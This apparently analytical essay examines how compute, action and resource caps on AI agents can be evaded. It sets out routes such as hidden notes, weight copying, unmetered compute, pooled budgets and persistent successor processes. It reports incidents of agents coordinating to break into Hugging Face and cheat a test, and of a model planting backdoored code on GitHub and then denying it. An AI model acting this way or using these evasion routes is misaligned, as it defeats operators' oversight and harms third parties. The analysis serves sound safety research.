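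To keep its work going, an agent could also leave notes where nobody counts them, such as in a code comment in the client's software or on a public web page. The next run would have to find them, but this may be easy for a copy of the same model, which would probably choose the same hiding place.

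## Limits on total compute

An agent can stay under a limit on serial steps by splitting its work into many short chains. A limit on total compute applies to all of those chains combined. If the limit is 10 million tokens, the agent can write either one chain of 10 million tokens or ten thousand chains of a thousand tokens each.

If the operator counts every instance's tokens toward one limit, the agent can't do more total work by adding instances or using faster hardware. It therefore has much less reason to rent servers or launch copies of itself than under a deadline alone. If it also has a deadline, extra machines may still help it use all its tokens in time.

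### Waiting costs almost nothing

A limit on compute does not limit calendar time, because an agent uses hardly any compute while it waits. Suppose an agent orders a server that takes three days to arrive, and the agent writes 200 tokens a day to check on the delivery. It uses 600 tokens during the wait. Daily checks for a year, long enough for Drexler's data centre to open, would use 73,000 tokens, less than one per cent of 10 million. If a simple program wakes the agent when the delivery arrives, the agent uses even fewer tokens.

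Waiting uses more of the limit if the limit also counts tokens the agent reads. An agent that rereads a 50,000-token conversation at every daily check would read about 18 million tokens in a year and exceed its limit. It could stay within the limit by writing a 500-token summary before it starts waiting and rereading only that.

A compute limit therefore allows many of the slow plans that a short deadline rules out. One example is working for the company that gives new workers access to its bank account after six months of good conduct. If the job takes 20,000 tokens a day, an agent with a limit of 10 million tokens would use about 3.7 million in six months and have 6.3 million left when it gets access.

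An operator can prevent this by also setting a deadline. An agent limited to one afternoon and 10 million tokens can't wait for the bank account, and faster hardware won't let it use more than 10 million tokens that afternoon. The agent can still do anything harmful that fits within both limits.

### Training a new model and copying an old one

Ten million tokens is a lot of text but very little computation compared with what developers spend on training a leading model. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and engineers call these the active parameters. For a model with 100 billion of them, 10 million tokens take roughly

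10⁷ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 250 million times as many as this limit allows. Both operation counts are approximate, but even if one were wrong by a factor of a hundred, an agent under this limit could not train a successor on that scale.

The agent could do some smaller training. Training a model on a token takes about three times as many operations as running the model on it. With 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, the agent could train an existing model of 100 billion parameters on about 3.3 million more tokens, roughly the length of 30 novels. This probably wouldn't make the model much more capable in general, but it could change how it behaves. The agent could also train a model from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens if the model had only 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current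 standards.

Copying a model takes almost no arithmetic. A model with 100 billion active parameters might have a trillion in total. At two bytes each, they fill 2 terabytes, which a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy in about 27 minutes. An agent might need to write only a hundred tokens to start the transfer. It would still need access to the parameters and somewhere to store them, but a limit on compute doesn't restrict either of these.

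A cap on use doesn't cover the computation that went into training, so the copy is as capable as the original from the start. If the copy runs on a machine that the operator doesn't meter, it can keep working after the original has used up its 10 million tokens.

### How much difference a larger budget makes

Few harmful tasks need nearly as much compute as a training run. To limit the others, an operator has to know how many tokens they take. The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how results changed when models received much larger compute budgets than evaluators usually allow.

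They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They also used results from two cybersecurity tests that the institute had already run, one on ten models and the other on five. Each model attempted each task five times under each set of conditions.

The budgets counted the tokens a model read as well as those it wrote, so they were much tighter than budgets of the same size that counted only written tokens. Once a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced its older parts with a summary so that the model could keep working.

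On the five main benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers to each task. The software returned a score in half of the runs and only a confirmation that it had saved the answer in the other half.

The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, between the largest budget that evaluators typically use and the study's cap. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

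| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Largest typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Operating a computer with typed commands | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changing real software | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | About 12 |
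| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many subjects | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical advice | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 |
| Capture the flag | Separate hacking exercises | 71 | Not given | 50 million | Not given | Not given |
| The Last Ones | A simulated attack on a company's network | 1, with 32 steps | Not given | 100 million | Not given | Not given |

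TerminalBench's gain of 1.3 points looks small because the cap was only 37 per cent above the largest typical budget. Its scores were rising nearly as fast per tenfold increase in budget as those on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is uncertain because it amounts to about 1.4 problems out of twelve and varied widely between models.

McFadyen and colleagues treated a model's results as having levelled off if, at the cap, they were rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, none levelled off before 64,000 tokens. Without feedback on their answers, all but Claude Opus 4.6 had levelled off by 5 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving for longer. The results on SWE-Bench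 Pro showed no clear pattern.

The other three tests showed the most room for improvement. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten on the capture-the-flag exercises at 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of the five were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it wasn't capable enough to get further, and so had Claude Mythos Preview, after completing most of the attack.

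The two hacking tests matter most here, because an agent might break into other computers to gain resources or escape its limit. A cap of 10 million tokens would have held most of these models back on at least some of the hacking tasks. But these results show no sign of a safe threshold. A model tested with 10 million tokens and then allowed 100 million may be able to carry out attacks it failed in testing.

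The hardest tasks tended to need both a newer model and a large budget. A task counted as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. Newer models could reach more tasks on all six benchmarks with more than one task. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag exercises, the increase was concentrated among the harder tasks.

Many runs failed well before they reached the cap. On FrontierMath, only 5 to 6 per cent of runs used all 10 million tokens. Most of the failed runs ended when the software stopped the model for submitting essentially the same answer at least three times. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used their whole budget. Better software might have helped the models find new approaches, and McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what extra tokens can achieve.

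Evaluators sometimes set the budget in money instead. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test of September 2026 caps each problem at $300 or 72 hours. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for earlier tests of The Last Ones, which allowed up to 100 million tokens. At that price, $300 would buy about 375 million tokens, most of them probably text that the model rereads.

Faster hardware allows more computation within the 72-hour part of Epoch's cap. In that time, an instance can write about 14 million tokens at 54 tokens a second, or 194 million at 750. Faster hardware doesn't increase what the $300 part buys unless it also makes tokens cheaper, but the same $300 buys more computation each time a provider cuts its prices.

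### One long attempt or ten short ones

An agent can use a fixed budget on one attempt or divide it among several. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the whole budget with ten separate runs using a tenth of it each. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it.

| Benchmark | Solved with one long run | Solved with ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs start to do better (tokens) |
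|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

The first two columns of results are for the full caps. Splitting the budget helped most with questions that a model can answer without tools. On the other three benchmarks, a model has to run programs and build on the results, so a tenth of a small budget often isn't enough to make progress.

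The gain also shrank as models improved. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved fewer problems with ten short runs than with one long one, even at the full 10 million tokens. Copies that share a compute limit may therefore do little to help a capable agent on long tasks, and could even worsen its results.

Ten attempts also help only if someone can pick out the successful one. This is easy for an agent trying to break into a server, because it can see whether it got in, but much harder for one giving medical advice. On HealthBench, another language model scored the answers. A check against two stronger models found that it scored 17 per cent of answers more than 0.2 too high, on a scale that runs up to 1, and 18 per cent more than 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out on average. But if only the best of ten attempts counts, scores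 that are too high matter more than scores that are too low, so some of the gain on HealthBench may be luck.

### Getting more out of the same limit

A better model can do more with the same number of tokens. On the capture-the-flag exercises, McFadyen and colleagues' fitted trend implies that the newest model wrote about a quarter as many tokens per solved task as the oldest, released a year earlier. On the 27 exercises that every model could solve, it wrote about 40 per cent as many. If an attack took 20 million tokens last year, a limit of 10 million would have prevented it then but might not prevent it now.

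The savings were smaller on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and there was no clear saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. A newer model may also perform more operations per token, so using fewer tokens does not necessarily reduce compute. An agent that can improve its own tools or instructions could do more within its limit in a single run.

A limit on tokens also doesn't count the computation done by programs that the agent runs. A modern AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so in about 33 minutes it can do 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, as many as the full 10 million tokens take. An agent that runs a program on such a chip for a day uses more than 40 times the intended limit on compute while writing perhaps a few hundred tokens.

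Operators can count the operations on their own chips, but not easily those on other people's. The agent might rent a server from another company or send questions to another company's AI system, where a hundred-token message could start a 10-million-token run. The compute limit does not prevent this, though limits on money or access may.

An agent under a compute limit therefore still has some reason to gain resources, as long as it can find ones the limit doesn't count. The tighter the limit, the more useful those resources are. An agent with 10 million tokens left may have no use for another server, but with 10,000 left, it may be unable to finish the task without one.

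### Limits on each run and on all runs together

Operators often give each run its own budget, which doesn't limit total compute across runs. At 10 million tokens per run, 250 million runs would take as many operations as training Grok 4. A service handling a million such runs a day would reach that number in 250 days. Training a model in so many small, separate pieces would be very hard, but many other projects are easier to divide.

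Separate budgets for each run restrict a large project only if the runs can't combine their work. In July 2026, many agents at OpenAI found a way to combine theirs.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use the flaw to break in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their runs.

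OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents with different budgets, and some had enough to run for days. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but on 8 July one set up a message board that others soon discovered. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test would score them, so that they could cheat.

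Many of the agents probably had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself to the agent that had started the board and asked for its notes. They had the same task, but the newcomer had a much larger budget left. The first agent reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research and sent it a file of findings. The first agent kept its own task and was still running later that day, but the newcomer could build on these findings without using any of its own budget to rediscover them.

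The newcomer later gave other agents hundreds of assignments, and some of those agents passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work from the newcomer, either directly or through other agents.

The group could therefore put far more computation into one project than any member's budget allowed. OpenAI has not published the budget sizes, but the records of individual runs were often many millions of tokens long. If 1,200 agents each used 5 million tokens on shared work, the total would be 6 billion. Wijk and colleagues also think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run.

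Agents also considered their remaining budgets when they divided the work. Some of the group's experiments could crash an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing. The newcomer told certain agents to act as recruiters, and they persuaded others with little budget left to take the risk. An agent that is about to run out of tokens loses less if its run ends early. Several of the recruited agents' runs crashed or ended while they were providing information to the rest.

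One agent with a very large budget left also agreed to end its run early for an experiment. It worried at first that it would lose its chance of success, but after others urged it to go ahead, it reasoned, "Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues could not determine how the experiment turned out.

This agent believed it had seen an answer it wasn't supposed to see, and that the test would disqualify it. So it may have thought it had little to lose, as did several other volunteers. But many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and their written reasoning often mentions wanting to help their "peers". A limit on each run restricts agents like these much less, because an agent that wants the group to succeed can use its last tokens to help a run that has plenty left.

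OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this led them to do the same through improvised channels. It had also trained the research model behind most of the activity to be unusually persistent.

The evidence about the agents' motives is uncertain because a model's written reasoning may not show why it acts. Wijk and colleagues also used AI agents to read most of the records, and they warn that these AI readers made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The messages themselves are stronger evidence that the agents pooled their work.

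OpenAI measured the budgets in reasoning tokens, which a model writes while it works through a problem, and gave some agents far more than its customers can use. Agents with larger budgets could work longer and were more likely to join the message board. Smaller budgets would probably have kept some agents off it, but OpenAI needed large budgets to find out the most its models could do.

The budgets also did not cover some of the computation. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and on a machine belonging to a customer of another company. None of their work on those machines counted as reasoning tokens.

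The budgets don't seem to have ended the attack either. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down, since the agents had not been discussing a point at which many of them would run out of budget. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

A single limit on the whole test might not have prevented this either. If 20,000 agents each need 5 million tokens for their own tasks, the limit has to be at least 100 billion tokens, and 1,200 agents could use 6 billion on a shared project without coming near it. An overall limit stops agents from getting more tokens by launching new instances, but not from using the tokens they already have for something else.

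To limit the shared project, the operator would have to count the compute used to produce each message an agent reads, much as a limit on serial steps has to count the steps that led to it. Under a limit of 10 million tokens, an agent that read the findings of three others, each of which had used 5 million, would be over the limit. This would stop agents from pooling their compute, but it would also stop most useful teamwork unless the operator gave approved teams a larger shared limit.

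The operator also has to know that the messages exist. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using an earlier message board, and in late June, staff investigating an alert had found another. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling such incidents still did not know that the agents had been communicating this way or understand why it mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the new board appeared the next day.

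## Limits on the number of actions

A few hundred tokens are enough to send a harmful message, so even a tight compute limit may allow one. A limit on actions restricts messages directly. If an operator allows five outgoing messages, the agent can't send a sixth, no matter how fast its hardware is or how long it waits. Running more instances doesn't raise the limit either, as long as they all share the same count.

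### Fifty commands or one script

Suppose the agent translating the manual has to rename fifty files. It can issue fifty commands, each in its own tool call, or write the same commands into a script and run the script with a single call. The files end up with the same names either way.

An agent that has to rename fifty files under a limit of ten tool calls will have forty files left if it uses a separate call for each one. If it uses a script, it can finish the job in one call and could run nine more scripts. If the operator counts commands instead of calls, a script that runs one command per file also has to stop after the tenth file. But a single command can rename every file in a folder, so even a count of commands can miss most of the work. A count of changed files would give fifty for the full job, whichever method the agent used.

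The same problem arises with messages. One call to a mailing program can send an email to ten thousand people. An operator worried about spam should therefore count deliveries, most reliably at the connection through which they leave. But opening one web page can also send dozens of requests through that connection, for images and other parts of the page, so a limit low enough to prevent spam might also stop the agent from loading ordinary web pages.

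Agents that can start other agents need a further rule. Waxell's *Recursion Bound Policy*, the documentation for a commercial control tool, describes separate default limits of 25 tool calls and three levels of agents started by other agents. The tool counts calls across the whole workflow. If each agent instead had its own 25 calls and used them all to start more agents, the third level would have 15,625 agents, which together could make about 390,000 calls.

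### Loops, guesses and review

A limit on the number of actions works well against loops. SC Media reports a 2026 simulation by Forcepoint, a company that sells security products, in which a research agent consulted a source that an attacker had tampered with. Every answer from the source included a long list of related topics, which the agent had been instructed to investigate. With no limit on the number of calls or on how deep it could follow these topics, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. A second agent had both limits and a "circuit breaker", which stops a run when tasks multiply too quickly. It made one call, at a simulated cost of $0.02.

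The figure of 500 comes from the demonstration's cap, so an agent without one could have continued. Forcepoint simulated the source instead of using a real website, and had not seen this attack in practice. Since the protected agent had three safeguards, the comparison doesn't show how much the call budget contributed. On its own, a budget of 25 calls would have limited the cost to $0.50.

Halving a limit on calls can cut the cost by more than half, because later calls often cost more. SC Media quotes an estimate by OWASP, a software security organisation, that the cost of a turn can rise from about $0.001 to $0.50 by turn 100 as the agent rereads a growing conversation. If the cost rises steadily, the 100 turns cost about $25, of which the first 50 account for about $6.

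A limit on actions also restricts trial and error against outside systems. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so an agent allowed ten guesses has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. With the same limit, an agent with a hundred possible excuses to give a client can try only ten of them. This protection disappears if the agent can practise where its attempts aren't counted. If it had a copy of the lock's software on its own machine, it could find the code there and enter it correctly the first time.

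A limit of ten actions also lets a person review everything an AI did in a run, which is rarely possible without a limit. After the break-in at Hugging Face, investigators used language-model agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 events, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026). At one minute per event, a person would have needed about 280 hours. But a low limit on each run doesn't keep the total low when there are many runs. According to the same paper, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs that might have had internet access. If each had contained only ten actions, reviewing them all at one minute per action would take one person nearly twelve years of full-time work.

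A limit on tool calls can make an agent's work harder to review. An agent with ten calls has a reason to put as much as it can into each one, and a reviewer may find fifty short commands easier to check than one long script. Operators who want a reviewable record may do better with a higher limit and a rule against scripts.

### Unlimited thought before each action

A cap on the number of actions doesn't limit how long an agent thinks between them. Forcepoint describes an attack that inserts an instruction before an ordinary question, telling the model to challenge its own reasoning from every possible angle. The model then uses far more tokens than the question needs, without calling any tool. MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the instruction to summarise a text a thousand times. A model could follow that instruction in a single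 very long answer.

Extra thought can also make each action more effective. An agent with one email left can compare a thousand drafts and predict how the recipient will respond to each. It can read what the recipient has published, if reading doesn't count as an action. A tighter limit makes this preparation more worthwhile, since a failed email uses up a larger share of the agent's remaining emails.

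Operators can limit how much an agent prepares for each action by also capping compute. With caps of 10 million tokens and ten actions, the agent has an average of a million tokens per action, which is still a great deal of preparation for one email.

### One packet per victim

Some actions have very large effects without much preparation. In January 2003, a program called Slammer spread across the internet by copying itself between computers through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

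The Slammer worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet, the unit in which data travels over the internet. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to open a connection to each machine and wait for a reply before sending itself, while Slammer sent its packet and moved on to the next address. Moore and colleagues observed one infected machine sending 26,000 packets a second. Slammer had no code meant to cause damage, but its traffic overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

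The Slammer worm could infect a vulnerable machine with one packet, but most of its packets missed. It chose addresses at random from about 4.3 billion, and 75,000 machines were vulnerable, so only about one packet in 57,000 would have reached one. If the machine that started the worm could have sent only ten packets to random addresses, it would almost certainly have infected no other machine.

A sender who already knew the address of one vulnerable machine could have started the Slammer outbreak with one packet. That machine would then have sent thousands of packets a second on its own, none of which would have counted towards the sender's limit. A limit of ten packets on every machine connected to the internet would have stopped Slammer, but a limit on the sender alone might not have.

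People could not have reviewed the outbreak in time either. Many networks began blocking the Slammer worm's packets within an hour, which reduced the traffic but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. When an action's effects spread this quickly, a reviewer has to approve it before the agent acts.

### Nineteen actions in 122 test runs

After an incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to decide what counts as one action. It had been testing how well AI agents could break into simulated company networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it did 122 runs of seven models, and in ten of them an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6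 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 found a real software project on the code-sharing site GitHub and wrongly concluded that it was connected to the test. The agent submitted a change that combined a working bug fix with hidden malicious code. If the maintainer had accepted the change, it could have compromised anyone who later downloaded the software, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

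A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied it and used a second account to post a favourable review of its own work. It also tried three versions of the malicious code, replacing each after someone noticed it. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

AISI's 19 actions are much larger units than tool calls. OpenAI describes one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions as reusing an access token that another company's agent had left in public, trying to recover accounts and get around request limits, and registering accounts with several providers. The run that included the attack on the GitHub project lasted 34.5 hours, according to the timeline in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), so it probably included hundreds of tool calls.

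A limit of ten would therefore have had very different effects depending on the unit. The 17 actions by Mythos 5 came from nine runs, so no run contained more than nine. A limit of ten actions, as AISI counted them, would not have stopped any of the runs. A limit of ten tool calls would probably have ended every run early, but would also have made the test useless, because breaking into a simulated network takes many more calls.

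A limit on posts to GitHub would have done more. It could have stopped the agent from replacing the code after each warning or endorsing itself from a second account. Only a limit of zero would have stopped the original submission, which might have been enough on its own if the maintainer had been less careful.

AISI warns against using the results to estimate how often this behavior occurs in ordinary use. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking. A mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible in some runs, though agents also attacked outsiders in runs where the task was possible. AISI had not told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone. After reading the instructions, Schneier (2026) argues in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models found loopholes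 in the rules rather than breaking them.

### One answer and no memory

At the lowest useful limit, the system receives a question, returns one answer and stops. Drexler proposes services of this kind as part of an argument that AI systems can safely check one another's work. A developer can apply the same fixed system to many problems without letting it remember earlier ones, so it makes a series of "history-blind, single-move decisions".

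Drexler wants to prevent the systems from cooperating against the people who use them. Suppose one system proposes designs and another looks for faults. If both remember past rounds, the critic could overlook a fault in one round in return for a favour in a later one. Without memory, neither can return the favour. Drexler also recommends using many different systems, giving each only the information it needs, and rewarding some of them for exposing others' errors.

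He considers the objection that extremely capable systems might guess that others like them exist and coordinate with them without communicating. He replies that they would also guess that some of the others differ from them and have reason to expose them, which makes deception risky. This depends on the systems really being different, since ten copies of one model could easily make the same dangerous choice without any agreement.

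A system that gives one answer can still affect the world through the person who reads it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* discusses systems that can only answer questions. It warns that people remain open to traps and manipulation and may come to depend on the answers, but it considers such systems safer than general AI systems that can act freely. The person may refuse the advice or notice a problem before following it.

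Drexler accepts that an adviser trained to produce results has a reason to manipulate its client. If ignored advice is worth nothing, an adviser rewarded for results tries to maximise P × V, where P is the probability that the client follows the advice and V is the value of the outcome if the client does. Suppose a plan is worth 10 and the client has a 50 per cent chance of following it when the adviser describes it honestly, so the expected result is 5. If exaggeration raises the chance to 90 per cent, the expected result rises to 9.

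Drexler's solution is to judge the advice only by V, the value of the outcome if the client follows it. The honest and exaggerated descriptions then both score 10, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. This removes one reason for manipulation, if training produces an adviser with this aim. The advice can still be bad, because a plan can have harmful effects that the score leaves out. He also expects competition to favour advisers that people find appealing, whether or not their advice is useful.

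A single answer can lead to many actions. If a client asks an AI system for a program and runs it without reviewing it, the program may send a million messages, although the system produced only one output. A service that answers a million people a day can also influence many of them in the same direction, even if it keeps no memory of them.

### Programs that keep running

An agent can use its last permitted action to start something that keeps acting without it after the task ends. For example, the agent translating the manual might use one tool call to schedule a program that checks for new editions every night and translates any it finds. After a year, the program would have run 365 times.

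The program could also be another agent. If the agent rents a server and starts a successor there, the successor has its own action count, or none. To prevent this, an operator can add the successor's actions to the original agent's count and, when the run ends, shut down every process the agent started. Both measures require the operator to know about the successor and control the machine it runs on.

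Stopping a process may be impossible once it has spread to other people's machines. Digital Health Insights reports that in another 2026 test, an Anthropic model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Ending the model's run would not have removed the package from any of them. Moore and colleagues warned that a more sophisticated worm than Slammer could infect every vulnerable machine and then lie dormant. If it finished spreading within ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably take hours or days, and people might never find many of the infected machines.

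An agent can also leave behind things that save later agents some actions. During AISI's tests, one agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. An agent limited to ten actions might use most of them to create an account and build up its profile, while the next agent could start with that account already in place.

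AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. That stopped the agents, but AISI still had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there.

### Limiting which actions an agent may take

An operator can also restrict the kinds of action an agent may take, with or without limiting the number of actions. The table compares a limit of ten tool calls of any kind with a rule that allows unlimited lookups on approved websites and no other tool calls.

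| What the agent tries to do | Ten calls of any kind | Only lookups on approved websites |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an endless list of related topics | Stops after ten lookups | Continues if the website is approved |
| Guess a code on someone else's system | Stops after ten guesses, unless a script makes them | Blocked |
| Submit malicious code to a public project | Possible | Blocked |
| Start a program that runs after the task | Possible | Blocked |
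| Persuade its client with a misleading answer | Possible | Possible |

AISI's agents had needed the internet to download tools. Since the incident, AISI has been adding network controls that can permit some kinds of traffic and block others; it already used such controls in all its other evaluations. A rule that allowed downloads but blocked new accounts and posts would have prevented the attack on the GitHub project, however many tool calls the agent had left.

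Software has to enforce the rule, because an agent may misjudge which actions the rule covers. AISI's researchers later recreated the test in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often decided without a valid reason that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. An agent that reasons this way might ignore a written rule against harming outsiders because it has concluded that no real outsiders would be affected.

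Restricting the kinds of action an agent can take has its own weaknesses. An agent can use a permitted web lookup to send information out by including that information in the address it requests. The operator also has to predict which kinds of action the task will need, which is easy for a translation but hard for a week of organising a conference.

For the conference, the operator could give each kind of action its own allowance, such as a thousand lookups, fifty emails to people on a list and three payments. The agent could then read widely without being able to send a thousand emails to strangers. But three payments could total $300 or $3 million, so the operator also has to limit the total amount spent.

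## Resource caps and how fast an agent can reach them

A resource cap limits how much of a resource, such as money, machines or energy, an agent may hold or spend. An agent organising a conference might get $5,000 and ten servers. The operator can't tell from these figures whether the agent has any reason to reach the cap, or how soon it could. Both depend on how long the resource takes to acquire and how much it speeds up the agent's work.

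### When gaining resources pays

Suppose a job would take an agent Q minutes with what it already has. It could instead spend a minutes acquiring something, such as a second server, that multiplies its rate of work by m. The job would then take a + Q/m minutes, so the acquisition saves time only if

a < Q(1 − 1/m)

If the server doubles the agent's rate, m is 2, and getting the server saves time only if it takes less than half as long as the job would have taken without it. If a thousand servers multiply the rate by a thousand, the agent can spend up to 99.9 per cent of that time getting them. If getting extra resources takes longer than the whole job would have, the agent finishes later than it would have without them, however much they raise its rate.

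Some jobs have no fixed length, and the agent does as much as it can before it must stop at time W. It completes W units of work if it acquires no additional resources and m(W − a) if it acquires them first, so the same inequality applies with W in place of Q.

Demaine, Ito and colleagues (2018), in *Cookie Clicker*, proved an equivalent rule for an online game. The player earns cookies at a rate G and can buy an item that costs y cookies and raises the rate by x. If the goal is M cookies, buying pays when

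M/y ≥ 1 + G/x

The time needed to earn the price, y/G, corresponds to a, M/G corresponds to Q, and 1 + x/G corresponds to m. Substituting these gives the first inequality again, except that it excludes the case where buying and not buying take equally long.

They also proved that a player who has chosen the next item to buy should buy it as soon as possible. The best plan is to buy for a while, then stop and let the items produce cookies until the player reaches the goal. An agent following such a plan would acquire everything early, so an operator who checked only the last hour of its run would see ordinary work. If the goal is instead a certain rate of production, the player never has a reason to stop buying before reaching it.

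The table applies the inequality to four jobs, assuming that each acquisition doubles the agent's rate. The two-minute rental, the three-day delivery and the one-year data centre are the earlier examples.

| Job | Acquisition must take less than | Rented server (2 minutes) | Delivered server (3 days) | New data centre (1 year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a sentence in one minute | 30 seconds | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
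| Translating a manual in four hours | 2 hours | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Organising a conference in a week | 3.5 days | Pays | Pays | Doesn't pay |
| Running a company for ten years | 5 years | Pays | Pays | Pays |

Drexler claims that an agent has nothing to gain from such investments when its task is bounded. This is true for the one-minute translation but not for the manual or the conference, even though those tasks also end. But the inequality includes only time. If the objective also penalizes the agent for using machines, as Drexler recommends, even the two-minute rental is not worthwhile when the penalty is large enough.

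Sometimes the agent only has to wait for better resources. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* compares starting a long calculation now with waiting to buy a faster computer. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, waiting *a* months multiplies the rate by 2^(*a*/18). Substituting this for *m* in the inequality shows that waiting finishes the calculation sooner only if it would take more than about 26 months on today's machine.

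A four-year calculation would finish half a year sooner if its start were delayed by about 16 months, which is the best delay for a job of that length. *Computational Asteroseismology* describes a project that was too short to benefit from waiting, so its researchers were right to build their computer straight away. An agent might likewise gain by waiting for better chips if its job would take several years, but not if it has only an afternoon.

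### The effect of faster hardware

The acquisition time has two parts. If D is the external delay, h is the thinking time at normal speed and s is the speed of the hardware relative to normal, then

a = D + h/s

In a run that stops after 60 minutes, suppose an agent can make an acquisition that doubles its rate. The acquisition involves an external delay of 5 minutes and, at normal speed, 40 minutes of thinking. The total of 45 minutes is above the 30-minute threshold, so the acquisition isn't worthwhile. If the agent thinks ten times as fast, the acquisition takes 9 minutes and is worthwhile. In the remaining 51 minutes, the agent does as much as it would have done in 102 minutes without the acquisition.

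Hardware only 60 per cent faster than normal would cut the acquisition time to exactly 30 minutes, and anything faster would make the acquisition worthwhile. The operator can achieve the same effect on the same hardware by giving the agent a tool that rents a server with a single call, which removes most of the 40 minutes of thinking.

Faster hardware has the opposite effect on a job of fixed size, because the job gets shorter too. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes at normal speed and consists entirely of the agent's own thinking. An acquisition that needs 5 minutes of external delay and 20 minutes of thinking takes 25 minutes, which is under the threshold of 30, so it is worthwhile. At ten times the speed, the job takes 6 minutes and the threshold falls to 3, but the acquisition takes 7 because the external delay is still 5 minutes. Faster hardware therefore strengthens Drexler's argument for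 jobs of fixed size and weakens it for jobs that continue until someone stops them.

### A model in which gaining resources is free

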